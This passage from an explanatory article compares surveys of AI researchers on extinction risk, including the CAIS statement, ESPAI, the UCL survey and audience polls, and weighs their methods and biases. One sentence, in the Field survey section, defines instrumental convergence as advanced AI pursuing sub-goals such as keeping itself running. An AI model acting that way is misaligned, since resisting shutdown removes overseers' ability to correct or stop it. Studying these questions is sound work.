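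The usual reply is that most signatories were academics, who had no AI company to protect. Hinton made this point about himself when he told Ng on Twitter that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the existential threat. Leaving was the first thing on Whittaker's list. The reply is a good answer to the claim that the statement was only a corporate manoeuvre, but academics can have interests too. Some work part-time for AI companies, and professors risk little by warning about extinction.

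Interests can also influence the critics. Meta was giving away its models when LeCun dismissed the danger, and strict rules on open-source AI would have hurt the company. He told TIME that working at Meta "colors my opinion, to some extent". Neither his interests nor Altman's prove their side wrong.

The 161 AI scientists who signed make up about 0.8% of a field of 20,000. Excluding the 52 who listed Google, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic leaves 109, or about 0.5%. Whether or not critics are right to doubt the motives of signatories with links to these companies, the views of the other 99% of researchers are still unknown.

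## What surveys of AI researchers have found

The CAIS list contains no information about the researchers who didn't sign. Surveys can supply some, because the people who run them choose whom to ask and can count who doesn't answer. But a survey misses the opinions of any part of the field left out of its sampling frame, the list of people to invite. And when the response rate is low, people with strong opinions can distort the result more. For example, if worried researchers are twice as likely to respond as unworried ones, a field in which one in three researchers is worried will look evenly split.

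### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

AI Impacts has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace and colleagues ran the 2023 survey that October, five months after the CAIS statement, and published it in a journal in 2025. They wrote to every recent author they could reach from five leading AI conferences and one leading journal. Of the roughly 20,000 people they contacted, 2,778 answered, a response rate of 15%.

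Respondents answered two kinds of question that covered possible catastrophe. In the first, everyone was asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also got one of three questions, chosen at random, about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

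| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

A median of 5% means that at least half of respondents gave 5% or more and at least half gave 5% or less. A 5% chance of ending humanity is enormous by the standards of other technologies, but someone who gives that figure still thinks humanity has a 95% chance of surviving.

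The figures aren't precise. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because it is only one of the ways those advances could cause extinction. Yet the median estimate for losing control was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording may well have changed the answers by several percentage points.

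Among respondents, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. In a separate question, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. But 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more, up from 49% in 2016.

Some reports made these answers look more uniform than they were. Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* said nearly 58% "agreed that AI could trigger catastrophic consequences". That is the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, but a researcher who answered 2% also thinks that AI could cause one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) claims a "broad consensus in the field" that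 catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat, citing the CAIS statement and the 38% figure. The 38% figure doesn't show whether the other 62%, who gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 10% chance, also consider the threat significant.

### The dispute over ESPAI's method

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many of the questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He pointed out that respondents had to assume high-level machine intelligence for some questions, though not every AI researcher expects it. He thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

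The assumption can't explain the 5% median, though, because the three questions about extinction or disempowerment don't include it and their medians were at least as high. Dietterich's broader complaint is harder to answer, because asking people about extinction makes them think about it. He also doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". That is a good reason not to treat their answers as a forecast, but people can believe things they haven't analysed carefully.

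Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and later regretted it, because it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the survey did not sample from the leading AI ethics conferences. She had ignored her own invitation, as she does most unsolicited requests for work, and suspected that junior people were more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues found that senior and junior respondents gave similar probabilities of an extremely bad outcome, so a skew toward junior people probably had little effect on the results. The criticism about conferences is fair, since people who study AI's present harms may well think extinction less likely.

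Critics also noted that the survey's funders included Open Philanthropy, which is associated with effective altruism, a movement that has made AI risk one of its main causes. Grace replied to this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. She wrote that funding for such surveys has been easy to find, so she had little reason to please any one funder, and that much of the money went to paying respondents in order to reduce bias.

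Most of her reply addressed whether worried people had been more likely to respond. The invitation called the subject "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, and 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Her best evidence came from a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. If especially worried people had raised the overall median, the median for this group should have been lower.

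That check doesn't cover sceptics who refused to take part, as Dietterich did. Grace cited a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of non-respondents stayed away because of their opinions, though she doubted the share was that high. Suppose it was, and that all of those roughly 1,700 people would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%. If everyone else invited resembled the respondents, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to 53%, and the median would still be 5%. Bringing the median below 5% would take about 2,800 such sceptics, or one non-respondent in six, which seems unlikely but not absurd.

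People may also be bad at expressing small probabilities. In a study by Karger and colleagues, members of the public gave estimates of existential risk from AI almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace answered that a researcher who meant 0.0001% would have entered 0% or 1%, not 5%. Her argument is fairly convincing, but nobody has repeated Karger's experiment on AI researchers.

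Grace conceded that it's unclear from the answers how much of the 5% is for literal extinction and how much is for permanent disempowerment or something similar. She thought there was some evidence that the extinction share was low. The CAIS statement mentions only extinction, which the typical researcher probably considers less than 5% likely.

### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) also objected to ESPAI's framing, and instead asked researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They found no ready-made list of AI researchers to sample from, so they built one from the 165,226 people who had written AI-related papers on arXiv, a broader group than ESPAI's.

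In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 of these authors, selected at random, and offered no payment. The paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. Of these, 5,318 finished it, and the researchers analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of those invited. They assumed some self-selection, writing that people interested in such questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly.

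Of these respondents, 3,718 answered the open question. The survey team sorted each answer into up to three of 51 categories. The most common worry, malicious use, appeared in only 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control, meaning whether AI acts in line with human values and stays under human control, appeared in 4.0%, and existential risk in 3.4%, or roughly 125 people's answers.

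The boundaries between these categories affect the result. Someone who wrote about AI escaping human control might have had extinction in mind, but their answer could have been counted under "alignment and control". The researchers also had separate categories for advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk and alignment, these come to at most 12%, and less if some answers were counted in more than one category. The 3.4% may therefore understate how many people worried most about such risks, but they were a small minority even on the most generous count.

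Among respondents, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

### Why 5% and 3% can both be right

ESPAI's respondents estimated a probability, while UCL's respondents named a single top worry. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction in some distant decade, and is certain that AI is spreading false information today, may well name misinformation as the top worry. If every AI researcher thought this way, the median estimate would be 5% and nobody would name extinction. Similarly, few homeowners would probably name fire as their biggest worry about their house, but many insure against it.

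ESPAI itself provides evidence for this, because respondents drawn from the same pool gave extinction a median probability of 5% and worried more about false information. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven possible problems deserve over the next thirty years, and 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for the spread of false information, more than for any other problem. A powerful AI system with badly set goals causing a catastrophe ranked below misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality, but more than 30% still thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

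ESPAI therefore does not show that most AI researchers expect extinction. The UCL survey also does not show that only 3% are concerned about it, despite the headline of Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), because someone whose greatest worry is unemployment may also worry about extinction. The 3.4% figure is evidence against the idea that extinction preoccupies the field, and O'Donovan and colleagues were right that public debate gives it far more prominence than most researchers would.

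### What happens when the audience chooses itself

Other groups have given much higher estimates on questions like ESPAI's. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people attending an event at Harvard University answered a question adapted from ESPAI's on extinction or similar disempowerment. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% range and their mean was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among ESPAI's respondents.

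The audience had chosen to attend an event on existential risk, which probably explains much of the gap. The paper lists other causes: the audience weren't a sample of AI researchers, they chose from ranges instead of writing a number, the question had an added remark about "unimpeded" AI development, and more than two years had passed.

In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Many of them have thought about the question for years, which is a reason to listen to their arguments. But people who think the risk is negligible rarely build a career on reducing it, so the attendees' median can't be taken as the median for AI researchers as a whole.

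Estimates can also be much lower when different people are asked. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Karger's team asked for the probability that AI will drive humanity extinct by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events. Surveys ask different questions, so their figures shouldn't be compared too closely, but people can support either a frightening or a reassuring view by choosing which group to cite.

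In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, Severin Field examined what divides them and found that they fall into two groups. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such concepts.

This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who already worry seek out the arguments while those who find the idea silly don't bother. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations. The same pattern appeared in a milder form in ESPAI, where respondents who had thought more about AI risks gave extremely bad outcomes a higher probability.

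### The CAIS sentence and later changes in opinion

No one appears to have surveyed AI researchers on whether they agree with the CAIS sentence, but some surveys have included similar questions. In Field's survey, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. However, a catastrophe can be much less severe than extinction, and a concern for researchers needn't be a global priority. In ESPAI, 70% favoured more safety research, but the question covered research on any risk from AI.

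The answers were less favourable when a question mentioned nuclear war. In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked computational linguists whether it was plausible that decisions by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues report that 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. Only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population answered, and the survey took place the year before the statement. Those who disagreed could still support the CAIS sentence, since someone can think a danger deserves priority without thinking it is as bad as nuclear war.

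All these survey answers are getting old. In October 2025, AI Impacts described the results of its 2024 survey as "coming soon". In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models one of ESPAI's questions and still used the researchers' answers from 2023 for comparison.

AI has since advanced much faster than those researchers expected. Grace and colleagues' respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. In September 2026, less than three years after the survey, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) also described dramatic changes in AI systems'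 autonomy and hacking skills within a year.

Researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome a low probability because they thought powerful AI was far away now have a reason to raise it. But faster progress doesn't always make researchers more worried. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which respondents expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, and the share of respondents who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%.

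There are signs that more researchers want AI development to slow down. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% said faster progress would. In the 2024 UCL survey, four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew (2025). In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The three surveys asked different people different questions, so the size of any shift is uncertain. Researchers can also want a slower pace because they fear for jobs or elections, even if they don't think AI will kill everyone.
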